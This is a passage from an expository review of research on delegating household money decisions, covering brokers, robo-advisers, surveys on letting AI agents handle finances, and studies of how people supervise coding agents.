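The brokers' clients took much more risk than the people without brokers. Their portfolios had betas, a measure of how strongly a portfolio moves with the stock market, that were about 0.5 higher. When the market rose or fell by 10%, their portfolios would typically move about 5 percentage points more. This was partly because many people without brokers had left their money in the plan's default option, a money market fund, which is safe but grows slowly. The brokers put clients into funds with higher fees, but they also got them into the stock market, where they could expect to earn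 more over a working life.

Late in the study period, after new members lost access to brokers, those most likely to have wanted one turned to target-date funds, which had become the default at one of the two remaining companies. Chalmers and Reuter found that the brokers' portfolios had similar market risk to target-date funds for people of the same age, but the target-date funds had significantly better returns after adjusting for fees and risk.

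So whether the brokers had helped depends on the alternative. The invented figures below illustrate this for a member with $50,000, assuming stocks beat cash by an average of 5% a year.

| What she holds | Share exposed to the stock market | Yearly cost | Expected yearly gain over cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broker's portfolio | 80% | 1.5% | $1,250 |
| Mostly the money market fund | 30% | 0% | $750 |
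| A target-date fund | 80% | 0.5% | $1,750 |

The broker leaves his client $500 a year better off if she would otherwise have left most of her money in the money market fund, but $500 a year worse off if she would otherwise have held the target-date fund. His advice and fees are the same in both cases. A study that compared his clients' returns with those of a cheap index portfolio would show a loss in both cases, even though he made her better off in the first.

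One weakness of the Oregon study is that two members with the same age, salary and education may still differ in ways that lead only one of them to see a broker, such as how much risk they want to take. The extra risk also may not have helped every client. Portfolios with higher betas lose more when the market falls, and someone who needs the money soon or would panic and sell might be better off in the safer fund. But a young employee whose entire pension is in a money market fund is probably making a costly mistake, and the brokers seem to have corrected it for many such employees.

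Evidence from outside retirement plans also suggests that some people invest only because an adviser gets them to. In 2001, five of Canada's ten provinces imposed stricter requirements on advisers who sold mutual funds, which reduced the supply of advice. Linnainmaa, Melzer, Previtero and Foerster estimated that this made people there 3 percentage points less likely to use an adviser, from a base of 35%, and 2.3 points less likely to own any mutual funds. Few of the people who lost advice appear to have chosen good funds themselves.

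Advisers can add value in other ways. In the Netherlands, Kramer found that clients with advisers spread their money more widely than people who invested alone, and von Gaudecker found that advised clients lost about as little through poor diversification as investors who knew a lot about finance. Cici, Kempf and Sorhage found that American brokers helped their clients avoid large taxable payouts from funds. Brokers lose no commissions by saving clients tax, so this fits the audit's finding that advisers help clients when doing so doesn't conflict with their own interests.

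Reuter and Schoar acknowledge that researchers often have no good way of knowing what a client would have invested in without an adviser. But they point out that the German bank clients could have gained from relying on advice only if their own choices would have been very bad. Reuter and Schoar also find it hard to imagine a client who is better off with an adviser who commits misconduct.

Comparing a client's portfolio with the best one available is still useful, because it shows how much a better adviser could have done for her. She can gain from her adviser and still pay him far too much. In Oregon, for example, the brokers' clients could have had the same stock market exposure for less if the plan had offered target-date funds earlier.

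The alternatives can also get worse for some clients while they improve for others. Sun found that when Vanguard's cheap index funds entered parts of the American market, funds that investors bought directly cut their fees, but funds sold through brokers raised theirs. The likely reason is that price-conscious clients left their brokers for the index funds, and those who stayed were less likely to notice an increase.

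An AI agent that recommends the same fairly expensive stock fund to everyone would help a user whose savings were in cash and harm one whose employer had already put her in a cheap target-date fund.

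## Who used automated portfolio managers, and with what results

Software was managing household savings long before language models existed. The first commercial robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Many of their customers handed over savings without speaking to a person, so their records are the closest precedent for letting an AI agent manage money.

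Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, describe how Wealthfront's basic service worked in 2015. A new client filled in a questionnaire about her age, income, savings and choices in hypothetical investment decisions. The software used her answers to assign her one of 20 risk scores, each with a fixed mix of ten cheap funds covering stocks, bonds, real estate and commodities. It then bought the funds. If rising stock prices later increased her share in stocks from, say, 60% to 68%, the software sold some stocks and bought bonds to restore the mix, which is called rebalancing. These trades did not need her approval. The service was free for accounts under $10,000 and cost 0.25% a year for larger ones.

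### Who signed up

Some early tools recommended trades but left the client to approve them. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied one that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It loaded a client's stocks, used three years of prices to calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk, and listed the trades needed to reach it. This was technically advice, but the client could approve all the trades with one click.

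Clients who used the tool were about the same age as those who didn't, and 71% of both groups were men. But users had more money invested. In less than two years, they logged in 658 times and made 186 trades on average, compared with 433 logins and 122 trades for non-users. The stocks users bought also did somewhat better, though both groups' purchases trailed the market.

At Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a human adviser explains the plan before the client accepts it. Software then makes the trades and reviews the portfolio every quarter. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining between 2015 and 2017. Their median portfolio was about $408,000. An earlier version of the research, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), reported an average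 age of 63.

Reher and Sokolinski studied whether less wealthy people would also delegate to software, using Wealthfront's unexpected cut in its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 on July 7, 2015. People with between $1,000 and $42,000 in savings, the second and third fifths of Americans by wealth, made up about 15% of Wealthfront's customers before the cut and about 31% of those who joined after it. The number of richer people joining did not jump similarly.

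The old minimum had clearly held some people back. More than half of the earlier customers in this middle group had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, a pattern that disappeared as soon as the minimum fell. But Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the cut increased the total number of customers by only about 13%. It also had no effect on the poorest fifth, for whom $500 was at least half their savings.

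### Which clients gained most

A little arithmetic explains much of what happened to the clients' portfolios. If someone divides her money equally among n stocks, each with volatility σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

Suppose each stock's volatility, σ, is 30% and the correlation between any two stocks, ρ, is 0.3. Going from one stock to two lowers the portfolio's volatility from 30% to about 24%. Going from ten stocks to twenty lowers it by less than one percentage point. Software that diversifies can therefore reduce risk much more for someone who holds one stock than for someone who holds ten.

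The Indian results fit this well. Clients who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, on average, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. But only about 38% of them increased the number at all. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. D'Acunto and colleagues found that already diversified clients traded more after using the tool, but their average returns did not improve. The extra trading brought the brokerage more fees.

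Clients might have tried the tool when they were already planning to reorganize their investments. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage had its human advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results held. The comparison is imperfect because the first group leaves out people who answered but weren't interested, while the second group still includes similar people.

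The median user tried the Indian tool only once. A single use can fix a badly diversified portfolio but can't keep it diversified. Vanguard's service kept managing portfolios without the client's attention, and it changed them much more. The share of clients' wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%.

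Rossi and Utkus measure the benefit with the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above cash by its volatility. If a portfolio beats cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 15%, its ratio is 0.33. Cutting the volatility to 13% without losing any return would raise the ratio by about 15%. For Vanguard's clients, the ratio rose by an average of 16.1%, mainly because their risk fell, though their expected returns also fell slightly.

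These clients chose to join, so Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal. But the software set the new portfolios by a formula that clients had not seen, so it is hard to credit the clients with the changes. (Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there, which gives him access to the data.)

The 2024 article reports that the biggest gains at Vanguard went to people who had held few stocks, few international funds and few index funds. The finding about stocks is uncertain, because the 2020 version found larger gains for people with more of their money in stocks. One version compared portfolios with a world stock index and the other with the American market, which may explain the difference. Both versions found that people with little in index funds gained more, and that those who stood to gain most were the most likely to join and the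 least likely to quit.

Vanguard's clients also paid more than they might have realized. The average charges on their funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but the service charged up to 0.30% on top. For a client with the median portfolio, fund charges would fall by about $530 a year and the new fee would add about $1,220, so she would pay almost $700 more in total. That may be a fair price for a better portfolio and less work, but a client who looked only at her funds' charges would think she was saving money.

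Clients saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450. They logged in more often than before, mostly for a quick look at how much they had, but spent less time overall on their investments. An increase in logins after someone delegates may therefore be weak evidence of oversight.

Reher and Sokolinski compared 1,913 people's own portfolios with the ones Wealthfront's software would have given them. This is unusually good evidence of how the software would change people's portfolios, because it includes people who decided not to join. The software's portfolios were much better diversified and had expected returns about 2 percentage points higher. Using these differences in a model of lifetime saving, Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the lower account minimum was worth as much to new customers as a permanent 0.8% increase in their spending, or $320 a year for someone who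 spends $40,000.

The estimated gain was 1.7% for people over 55 but only 0.6% for those under 35, largely because many younger people would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. These are predictions from a model, and the customer data end less than eight months after the cut. The customers were probably more sophisticated than most Americans. Reher and Sokolinski argue that less sophisticated people would gain more, since the software gives the same portfolio to everyone who gives the same answers.

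### Financial literacy and the choice of software

People with little financial knowledge may have the most to gain from automated portfolio managers, so it matters whether they sign up. In surveys about human advisers, people who knew more about finance were more likely to consult an adviser but somewhat less likely to let the adviser decide. *Financial literacy, robo-advising, and the demand for human financial advice* (Aristei and Gallo, 2026) used the Bank of Italy's 2023 survey of adults to test whether a similar pattern holds for automated managers.

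People who scored higher on financial literacy were less likely to use robo-advice, a pattern similar to the one for human advisers. People who rated their own knowledge highly were more likely to use it, whereas UniCredit customers who thought they knew a lot tended to decide alone. Robo-advice was also more common among people with better digital skills and more trust in financial innovation.

Someone who knows little but thinks she knows a lot would probably have avoided a human adviser. The Italian results suggest she may well use software. She may feel still in charge with an app, or she may like not having to admit she needs help, though the survey can't confirm either explanation. If she checks the app's work, as confident clients of human advisers tend to do, she will miss many of its faults.

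Aristei and Gallo also found that people tended to use robo-advice alongside independent advisers but in place of those who were not independent. Some users therefore have a professional who could spot a bad recommendation, while others may have swapped a conflicted adviser for a program and have nobody else to ask.

In the American and Indian records, by contrast, early users were active or wealthy investors, which suggests they knew more about finance than non-users. But those researchers studied people who already had investments, and two of the three services drew on a firm's existing clients. The Italian survey covered adults in general, so it is the better guide to who might use a widely available AI agent. However, it measured use of automated advice, and many users may have made the final decision themselves.

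### When people preferred an algorithm

*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment run from the University of Innsbruck and other universities. In it, 550 working Swedes made 25 investment decisions, each time dividing 100 kronor (about $11) among two or five assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. Afterwards they could pay a small fee to replace their own choices with someone else's.

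The alternative was an algorithm for some participants and, for others, one of several hundred finance professionals who also took part in the study. Some of these professionals were paid exactly what their client earned, while others received a flat 200 kronor. Participants knew how their professional was paid.

| Who would decide instead | Participants who delegated | Rise in delegation with one standard deviation more trust |
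|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 37.9% | 17.4 points |
| A professional paid the same as the client | 25.9% | 12.1 points |
| A professional paid a flat fee | 16.9% | 6.8 points |

The two groups of professionals had the same kind of training, so the 9-point difference between them shows that participants cared about incentives. Participants heard the pay arrangement explained just before they chose, which rarely happens at a bank. Even so, their caution contrasts with how people responded to the bank chatbot that Greubel and colleagues tested, which influenced them just as much after they learned of the bank's interest. People may consider incentives when choosing an adviser and then forget them once the adviser starts giving advice.

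Trust mattered for all three options. It seemed to matter most for the algorithm, but the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Participants answered the questions about trust after they had decided, so some answers may have been justifications for their decisions.

Participants who made better decisions themselves were less likely to delegate to the algorithm, by about 8 percentage points for each standard deviation in decision quality. Holzmeister and colleagues measured that quality by counting mistakes, such as choosing a mix that paid less than another if the coin landed one way and no more if it landed the other. Scores on a financial literacy test had no measurable effect on delegation.

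Participants who delegated also asked for more risk than they thought they had taken themselves, as *Money Doctors* predicts. That theory is about trust in a person, but many of these participants had chosen an algorithm.

The experiment may misjudge how attractive delegation is in real life. Participants could not lose their initial 100 kronor, which made delegating safer. But they had already made all 25 decisions, so delegating saved them no work. Only about 7% of the people invited finished the study.

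Holzmeister and colleagues also asked participants who invest about their actual behavior. On a scale from 0 to 10, these participants rated their tendency to delegate to professionals at 3.4 and to algorithms at 1.7, the reverse of the preference in the experiment. This may be partly because few Swedish banks were promoting robo-advisers at the time. Participants may also have trusted university researchers' software more than a bank's, and the researchers had promised in the instructions that the algorithm would maximize expected profit, which no company could honestly promise so simply.

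### Why so few people signed up

The five largest American robo-advisers managed $283 billion in 2020, up from about $30 billion in 2015. But in 2017, Betterment and Wealthfront together reported fewer than half a million customers, and reported customer counts can be inflated. Reher and Sokolinski found 9,702 people with money at Wealthfront when its public filings listed 61,000 clients, because the filings included people who had opened an account but never funded it. In early 2019, Vanguard's service, which included human advisers, managed more than all the other robo-advisers combined.

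Clients seem to want human advisers more for reassurance than for skill at choosing investments. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Walther, Greig and their co-authors studied a service that managed portfolios automatically but randomly assigned clients to human advisers, who offered different standards of support. Because the assignment was random, anxious clients could not seek out the most attentive advisers.

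The researchers used the differences in clients' behavior to separate three reasons for avoiding an algorithm. A client might expect it to perform badly, be unsure how it will perform, or dislike dealing with it. Human contact eased all three, but continuing dislike mattered most. Evidence of good returns would therefore win over only some reluctant clients. Rossi and Utkus also found that human involvement made people more likely to join Vanguard's service and less likely to leave. Brookings, an American research organization, describes human support as a way to attract people who don't trust automation enough to rely on it alone.

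This reluctance often doesn't appear in experiments, perhaps because the algorithm's decisions don't affect participants afterwards. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no preference between human and automated advisers, but its participants invested imaginary money.

Some obstacles to using robo-advice have little to do with feelings about software. Reuter (2022) suggests that people may overestimate how good their own portfolios are, and notes that most middle-class Americans could not get robo-advice in their workplace pension, where much of their money is. Many of them already had a target-date fund. Reuter and Schoar cite a study of retirement plans in which 2.9% of members in their fifties with such a fund sought advice on retirement income in a given year, compared with 8.3% of other members. Delegating one financial decision may make people less inclined to seek advice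 on later ones.

Offering good advice may not be enough either. Rossi and Utkus describe an experiment by Bhattacharya and co-authors in which very few German investors followed the unbiased advice they were given. Holzmeister and colleagues add that the investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to obtain it. Investors don't have to act on recommendations that a service carries out itself, but they still have to sign up for the service.

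AI agents could overcome some of these obstacles. They can answer questions at any hour and may come with an app people already use. If talking to an agent reduces the discomfort, as human contact did, many more people may delegate, whether or not the agent invests well.

### Fixed rules and a firm that answers for them

Robo-advisers were easier to inspect than AI agents are. Anyone could fill in Wealthfront's questionnaire with invented answers, see which of the 20 portfolios it recommended, and know that every client with the same score would get that portfolio. An AI agent might recommend different funds to two people who describe the same finances in different words. An auditor would have to test many conversations and might still miss one that goes wrong.

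Robo-advisers also had a narrow job. One that misjudged a client's tolerance for risk could leave her with too many stocks, but it could not use her savings to pay a stranger or take out a loan in her name. Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, defines robo-advising more broadly, as automated advice for any household choice. But the good results come mostly from spreading money across low-cost funds, a task on which economists largely agree, so they are much weaker evidence about whether software would choose well between insurance policies or mortgages.

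Fixed rules don't prevent conflicts of interest. The Indian brokerage chose up to 15 extra stocks for its tool to consider, without a strict rule for choosing them. It considered these the easiest stocks to trade, but a firm could use the same feature to promote stocks it wanted to sell. Reuter and Schoar warn that households and regulators may both be unable to see conflicts built into an algorithm. Explanations may not help much either. *Agentic AI* argues that robo-advisers' explanations built trust without giving clients any influence over how the software reached its recommendations.

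Robo-advisers' clients knew who was responsible. Robo-advisers operated under existing rules for investment advice, and one firm typically designed the portfolio, placed the trades and collected the fee. Clients could safely pay little attention partly because a regulated firm was answerable for a limited task. With Robinhood's trading agents, the customer picks another company's model, writes the instructions and bears the losses. People who pay as little attention to an AI agent may not have the protection that robo-advisers' clients had.

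## Who uses AI for money decisions, and how much they let it do

Many people already have a chatbot on their phones and can ask it about money at any time, whereas a household had to seek out a robo-adviser and move money to it. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts that 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India wrote between August and October 2025. Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users discussed financial services at least once, although these discussions made up only 5% or 6% of all conversations.

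The Americans asked most often about bank accounts, credit and payments, while the Indians asked most often about investments. About 14% of the American finance conversations touched on public benefits, such as unemployment pay and food assistance. Human advisers probably hear few such questions, since many turn away anyone without substantial savings.

### Inform, shape and act

Bilal and colleagues sorted the requests by how much of the decision the user handed over. Their three levels, inform, shape and act, correspond roughly to information, advice and delegation. At the inform level, users want facts or an explanation, such as how compound interest works. At the shape level, they want help with a choice, such as whether to refinance a mortgage or how to pay off a debt in three months. At the act level, they tell the AI to do something, such as transfer money or cancel a subscription.

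| Level | Share of American finance conversations | Share of Indian finance conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can contain several kinds of request. Roughly 45 American and 13 Indian conversations, out of about 28,000, were at the act level.

Even these few users mostly made the decisions themselves. Nearly all of them gave the AI precise instructions, often for budgeting or tracking their spending. Someone who tells an agent to send £500 to John has delegated the payment but not the decision to pay him. Bilal and colleagues found that almost nobody let the AI choose, for instance by asking it to find the best savings account and move their money there.

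The exact shares at the act level are uncertain because a program assigned the labels, and most of the requests for action used to train it were invented with a language model. For fully delegated decisions, 96% of the training examples were invented. The researchers did this because they had so few real examples, so the finding that such requests were rare is more reliable than the percentages.

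The shape level may include a good deal of hidden delegation. A user who asks which fund to buy and buys it without looking at any others has left the choice to the chatbot almost as completely as one whose agent places the order. Bilal and colleagues conclude that people keep the final say, but the logs end with the chatbot's answer and don't record how many people simply followed it. *The Money Prompt*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, gives some reason to think that many do. It found that four in ten Americans who use AI to manage money said it had fully or mostly replaced their previous approach. Some of them may no longer have another source to compare its answers with.

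### What chatbots could do in 2025

Bilal and colleagues studied volunteers who sold their chat histories to a data company. In the American sample, 58% were under 35, compared with 29% of all adults, and 52% lived in households with incomes under $50,000, compared with 30% of all adults. The Indian sample was 77% male and 89% under 35. AI users tend to be young, so the samples represent AI users better than they represent either country's population. But people who sell their chat histories are probably less guarded than most, and some may also be more willing to discuss money with a chatbot.

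The timing of the 0.3% figure matters more, because hardly any chatbot could reach a user's money in the autumn of 2025. PYMNTS reports that Perplexity added connections to financial accounts in April 2026, Claude added one in May, and ChatGPT added bank and card connections for paying subscribers in May and June. These mainly give an assistant information to base its advice on. Robinhood and Scalable Capital opened their accounts to trading through AI later still. Few people will ask a chatbot to pay a bill if they know it can't, so the 0.3%, a baseline from before most agent products existed, doesn't show how many people would delegate to an agent that could.

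But new features don't always attract users. The share of consumers who used ChatGPT to manage money fell from 17% to 15% after it added bank connections, while Claude and Gemini each gained one percentage point.

### What people say they would allow

Companies have also asked people how much they would let AI do. Randall's *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,000 American adults, run in September 2026 by FIS, which sells technology to banks, and the research firm Kantar. That month Attest, a consumer research company, surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain and 2,000 in the United States, and Ingham's *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (2026) reports the British answers. PYMNTS has surveyed Americans every month since September 2025 and had collected 31,447 responses a year later. Its *61% of Consumers Would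 Consider AI-Recommended Financing* (2026) describes a question it asked about a narrower case, in which an AI recommends how to finance a purchase and the shopper decides.

| What the AI would do | Pollster and country | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend financing, with the shopper deciding | PYMNTS, US | 61% |
| Freeze a suspicious charge without asking first | FIS, US | 57% |
| Pay a recurring bill the user has already approved | FIS, US | 55% |
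| Send money to a person or business | FIS, US | 47% |
| Open a new savings account | FIS, US | 43% |
| Cancel unused subscriptions without asking each time | Attest, UK | 41% |
| Apply for a loan or credit card | FIS, US | 40% |
| Manage money from day to day | FIS, US | 37% |
| Switch insurance or utilities to a better deal | Attest, UK | 30% |
| Move savings to a provider with a better rate | Attest, UK | 17% |
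| Manage money directly | PYMNTS, US | 16% |
| Buy and sell investments | Attest, UK | 10% |

Ingham reports that three-quarters of British adults would let AI handle financial tasks, but only one in ten would let it trade.

People generally said they were more willing to hand over tasks whose mistakes show quickly, such as canceling a subscription, than tasks whose mistakes can stay hidden for years, such as moving savings. Whether they sense this difference or just care more about larger sums, their caution would protect them where they most need it, if they act as they say.

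Insurance and loans are exceptions, since a bad choice of either can easily go unnoticed. Three in ten British adults would let an AI switch them to a better insurance or utilities deal, and the share was 54% among the most engaged AI users. In the FIS survey, 40% of Americans were comfortable with an AI applying for a loan or credit card.

### Why the answers range so widely

FIS and PYMNTS both asked Americans in the summer or autumn of 2026 about letting AI manage their money, and one found more than twice as much willingness as the other. FIS asked whether people were ready to hand over "day-to-day" money management to an assistant, which suggests groceries and bills. PYMNTS asked whether they were interested in AI managing their money "directly", which suggests a loss of control. Small differences in wording can change answers a lot when people have never used the product and have no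 settled opinion about it.

They can also change what respondents think they could lose. When FIS asked for the top three conditions for trusting an AI with their money, 58% chose a refund guarantee for mistakes and 56% chose a human who could review and override decisions. Some respondents may have imagined a product with both when they said they were ready, but Robinhood's trading agents come with no refund guarantee.

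Respondents may not agree on what an agent is either. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. That is hard to believe if an agent means software that takes actions. Many respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot that answers questions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes this confusion as common in user surveys.

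Survey results differ even on facts that respondents should know, such as whether they pay for AI. PYMNTS found in *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) that 4.5% of American consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, while Attest found that 20% of British consumers pay for a generative AI subscription. Attest counted any generative AI service, and the countries differ, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a more than fourfold gap.

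These companies also have products to sell, and they choose which questions to ask. FIS concluded that banks should begin with AI that protects money. SEON concluded that businesses need to tell helpful agents from harmful ones, which its software is meant to do. Both may be right, but academic and nonprofit researchers have less reason to favor an answer. Their surveys, however, have mostly covered whether people use AI at all. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey by Bick and colleagues in which about a third of Americans had used generative AI outside work by late 2024.

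Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than the overall percentages it reports, because everyone answers the same question. PYMNTS's series is especially useful because it has repeated its question over time. Interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in autumn 2025 to 16% in summer 2026, while the share of Americans using AI for money matters rose slightly, to 24%.

### Age, sex and income

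Answers differ more by age than by anything else in these surveys. FIS found that 58% of adults under 30 and 61% of those aged 30 to 45 were willing to let an AI assistant manage their money day to day. The share fell to 33% of those aged 46 to 61, 11% of those aged 62 to 69, and 3% of those 70 and over.

SEON asked more specifically about an agent using respondents' credit cards to complete purchases they had requested. Half of respondents were uncomfortable with this, and the share was 34% among millennials and 65% among baby boomers. Women were more likely than men to be uncomfortable (56% versus 43%). In the Italian bank survey, by contrast, women were somewhat more likely than men to leave decisions to a human adviser.

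The age gap is smaller for using AI than for being willing to let it act. PYMNTS found that 17% of baby boomers and older people had used AI to manage money in the past year, up from 13%. Among Generation Z, the share had slipped to 28%. Older people seem to be trying these tools for information but refusing to let them act.

Older people are also less sure they can supervise an agent. In a SEON survey, 61% of baby boomers had little or no confidence that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate, compared with 28% of millennials. SEON didn't test whether the millennials were right to be confident. FIS found that adults under 46 were more likely than older people to have encountered an AI impersonation scam or to know someone who had, but also more confident that their bank would stop one. People who expect their bank to catch a problem may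 check less carefully themselves.

People with money worries seem to use AI less. PYMNTS found that 20% of people who lived paycheck to paycheck and struggled to pay their bills used it to manage money, compared with 27% of those who did not live paycheck to paycheck. This gap is modest compared with the one between rich and poor households in the use of human advisers. Chatbots appear to reach people whom advisers ignore, though a smaller share of them than of people who are comfortably off.

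Experience with AI is the other strong predictor of willingness. Among PYMNTS's most active AI users, 41% wanted AI to take a hands-on role in managing their money, compared with 16% of everyone surveyed. PYMNTS's *Why AI’s Most Experienced Users Ask Agents Different Questions* (2026) reports that seasoned users rely on AI for a wider range of activities, including managing money. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, names experience and pressure as the two predictors of who is ready to hand over control first. Using AI may lead people to trust it, but people who trusted it from the start are also more likely to have become heavy users, and surveying each person only once can't separate the two explanations.

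### Who already uses these tools

Blank and colleagues used browsing records, which don't depend on what people tell pollsters, to see who had visited ChatGPT by the end of 2023 and by the end of 2024. The records came from households that let the measurement company Comscore track browsing on their home computers. The researchers weighted the data to match American internet users by income and age.

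| Household | Had used ChatGPT by late 2023 | Had used ChatGPT by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Over the year, the gap between high- and low-income groups grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, and the gap between young and old grew from 7.8 to 13.5. The poorest households did not fully fit this pattern, probably because they include many students and recent graduates.

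The records leave out phones, so they understate use, perhaps especially among poorer households that have no computer. They also cover all uses of a chatbot, not just financial ones, and don't cover agents. Still, they show what households actually did, and the results point in the same direction as the surveys.

Most of the evidence on agents themselves comes from the workplace. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A skill file tells an agent how to do a particular task, so someone who writes one has usually decided to delegate that task. Lee and colleagues measured how closely the files' descriptions matched the tasks of 748 occupations. Computer programmers and management analysts scored near the top, and roofers and oral surgeons near the bottom.

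Scores rose with pay among occupations that normally required a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that required a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-educated workers may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may have more freedom to decide whether to automate it. The scores describe occupations, not the people who wrote the files, so a programmer who writes a skill file for bookkeeping raises the score of bookkeepers even if no bookkeeper uses it.

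Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, looked instead at the tools that let agents act. He found 177,436 of them in public collections, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, while the share of tools that only read or analyze data fell. Packages mainly for software and other IT work made up 90% of downloads. Those for business management, finance and customer service together made up about 5%.

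The number of packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This growth is an early sign of what agents will be able to do, but a download shows only that someone installed a package. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

About half of the downloads came from the United States and a fifth from Western Europe. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, offer one reason richer countries lead. They had language models rate how much of each occupation's work an agent could at least partly take over, and estimated the share at 48.7% of employment in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. Poorer countries have more farm and manual work, which has to be done physically. Across 101 countries, use of Claude closely followed these estimates. The estimates explain little about household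 finance, though, because a farm worker whose job no agent can do may still want one to compare loans. In Bilal and colleagues' data, Indian users asked about money nearly as often as American users.

### Do people who know least delegate first?

The first people to delegate money decisions to AI agents are probably not the ones who know least about finance. Households that adopted ChatGPT early tended to have higher incomes, people in financial difficulty used AI for money less, and the first people to build agents were technically skilled. Financial literacy generally rises with income and education. This newer evidence mostly conflicts with the Italian surveys of human advice and robo-advice, which suggested that people with little financial literacy would be among the first to hand decisions to AI agents.

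Young adults, however, are among the lowest scorers on the standard three-question test of financial literacy, and they are far more willing than older people to let AI manage their money. A 25-year-old who earns a good salary but doesn't understand how inflation affects savings fits the profile of an early user well. None of these studies of AI use tested people's financial literacy, so income and age are only rough indicators of it, and here they suggest different conclusions.

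Older people were the most likely to delegate to a human adviser, but they are now the least likely to want an AI agent. That gives them some protection, though it may not last if their bank adds an agent to an app they already use.

In one respect, people who know more do delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task, so even an accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if he told the agent exactly which bookkeeping rules a program had to follow. The agent took 12 actions after a typical instruction from an expert and five after one from a novice.

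Much of that difference comes from experts doing different work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks by people in similar occupations, each step up the five-point expertise scale added about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% from novice to expert. The expertise rating also depended partly on how precisely the user gave directions, and an agent can more easily carry out precise instructions without asking questions.

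This need not conflict with the surveys of human advisers, because people can delegate the work without delegating the decision. In an average session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An investor who knows what she wants can have an agent place forty trades on her instructions. A less knowledgeable investor who asks for a single trade but lets the agent choose the stock delegates much more of the decision, even though the agent's log would contain far fewer actions.

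### How supervision changes with experience

The best records of how people supervise agents also come from Claude Code. Users normally have to approve each action, such as changing a file or running a command, but they can turn this requirement off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

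Over the same period, users interrupted the agent more often. Newcomers did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent, but had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Users who have switched off approval requests can't refuse a proposed action the way newcomers can, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore replace refusals, in which case users aren't catching any more problems than before. Interruptions also aren't always a form of oversight. In Anthropic's sample, about a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck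 or doing too much.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Many people who distrusted the agent probably gave up long before that. The rise in automatic approval could partly reflect who stayed, rather than individual users becoming more trusting.

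Among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on the most complex. Financial work made up at most a few percent of these agents' actions, but it included cryptocurrency trading with very little human direction. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Agents can make up for some missing supervision by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. This could help when a household's instructions are vague, as with the saver who asked for somewhere "cheap and sensible" for her pensions, but not when the agent is confidently wrong and so has no reason to ask.

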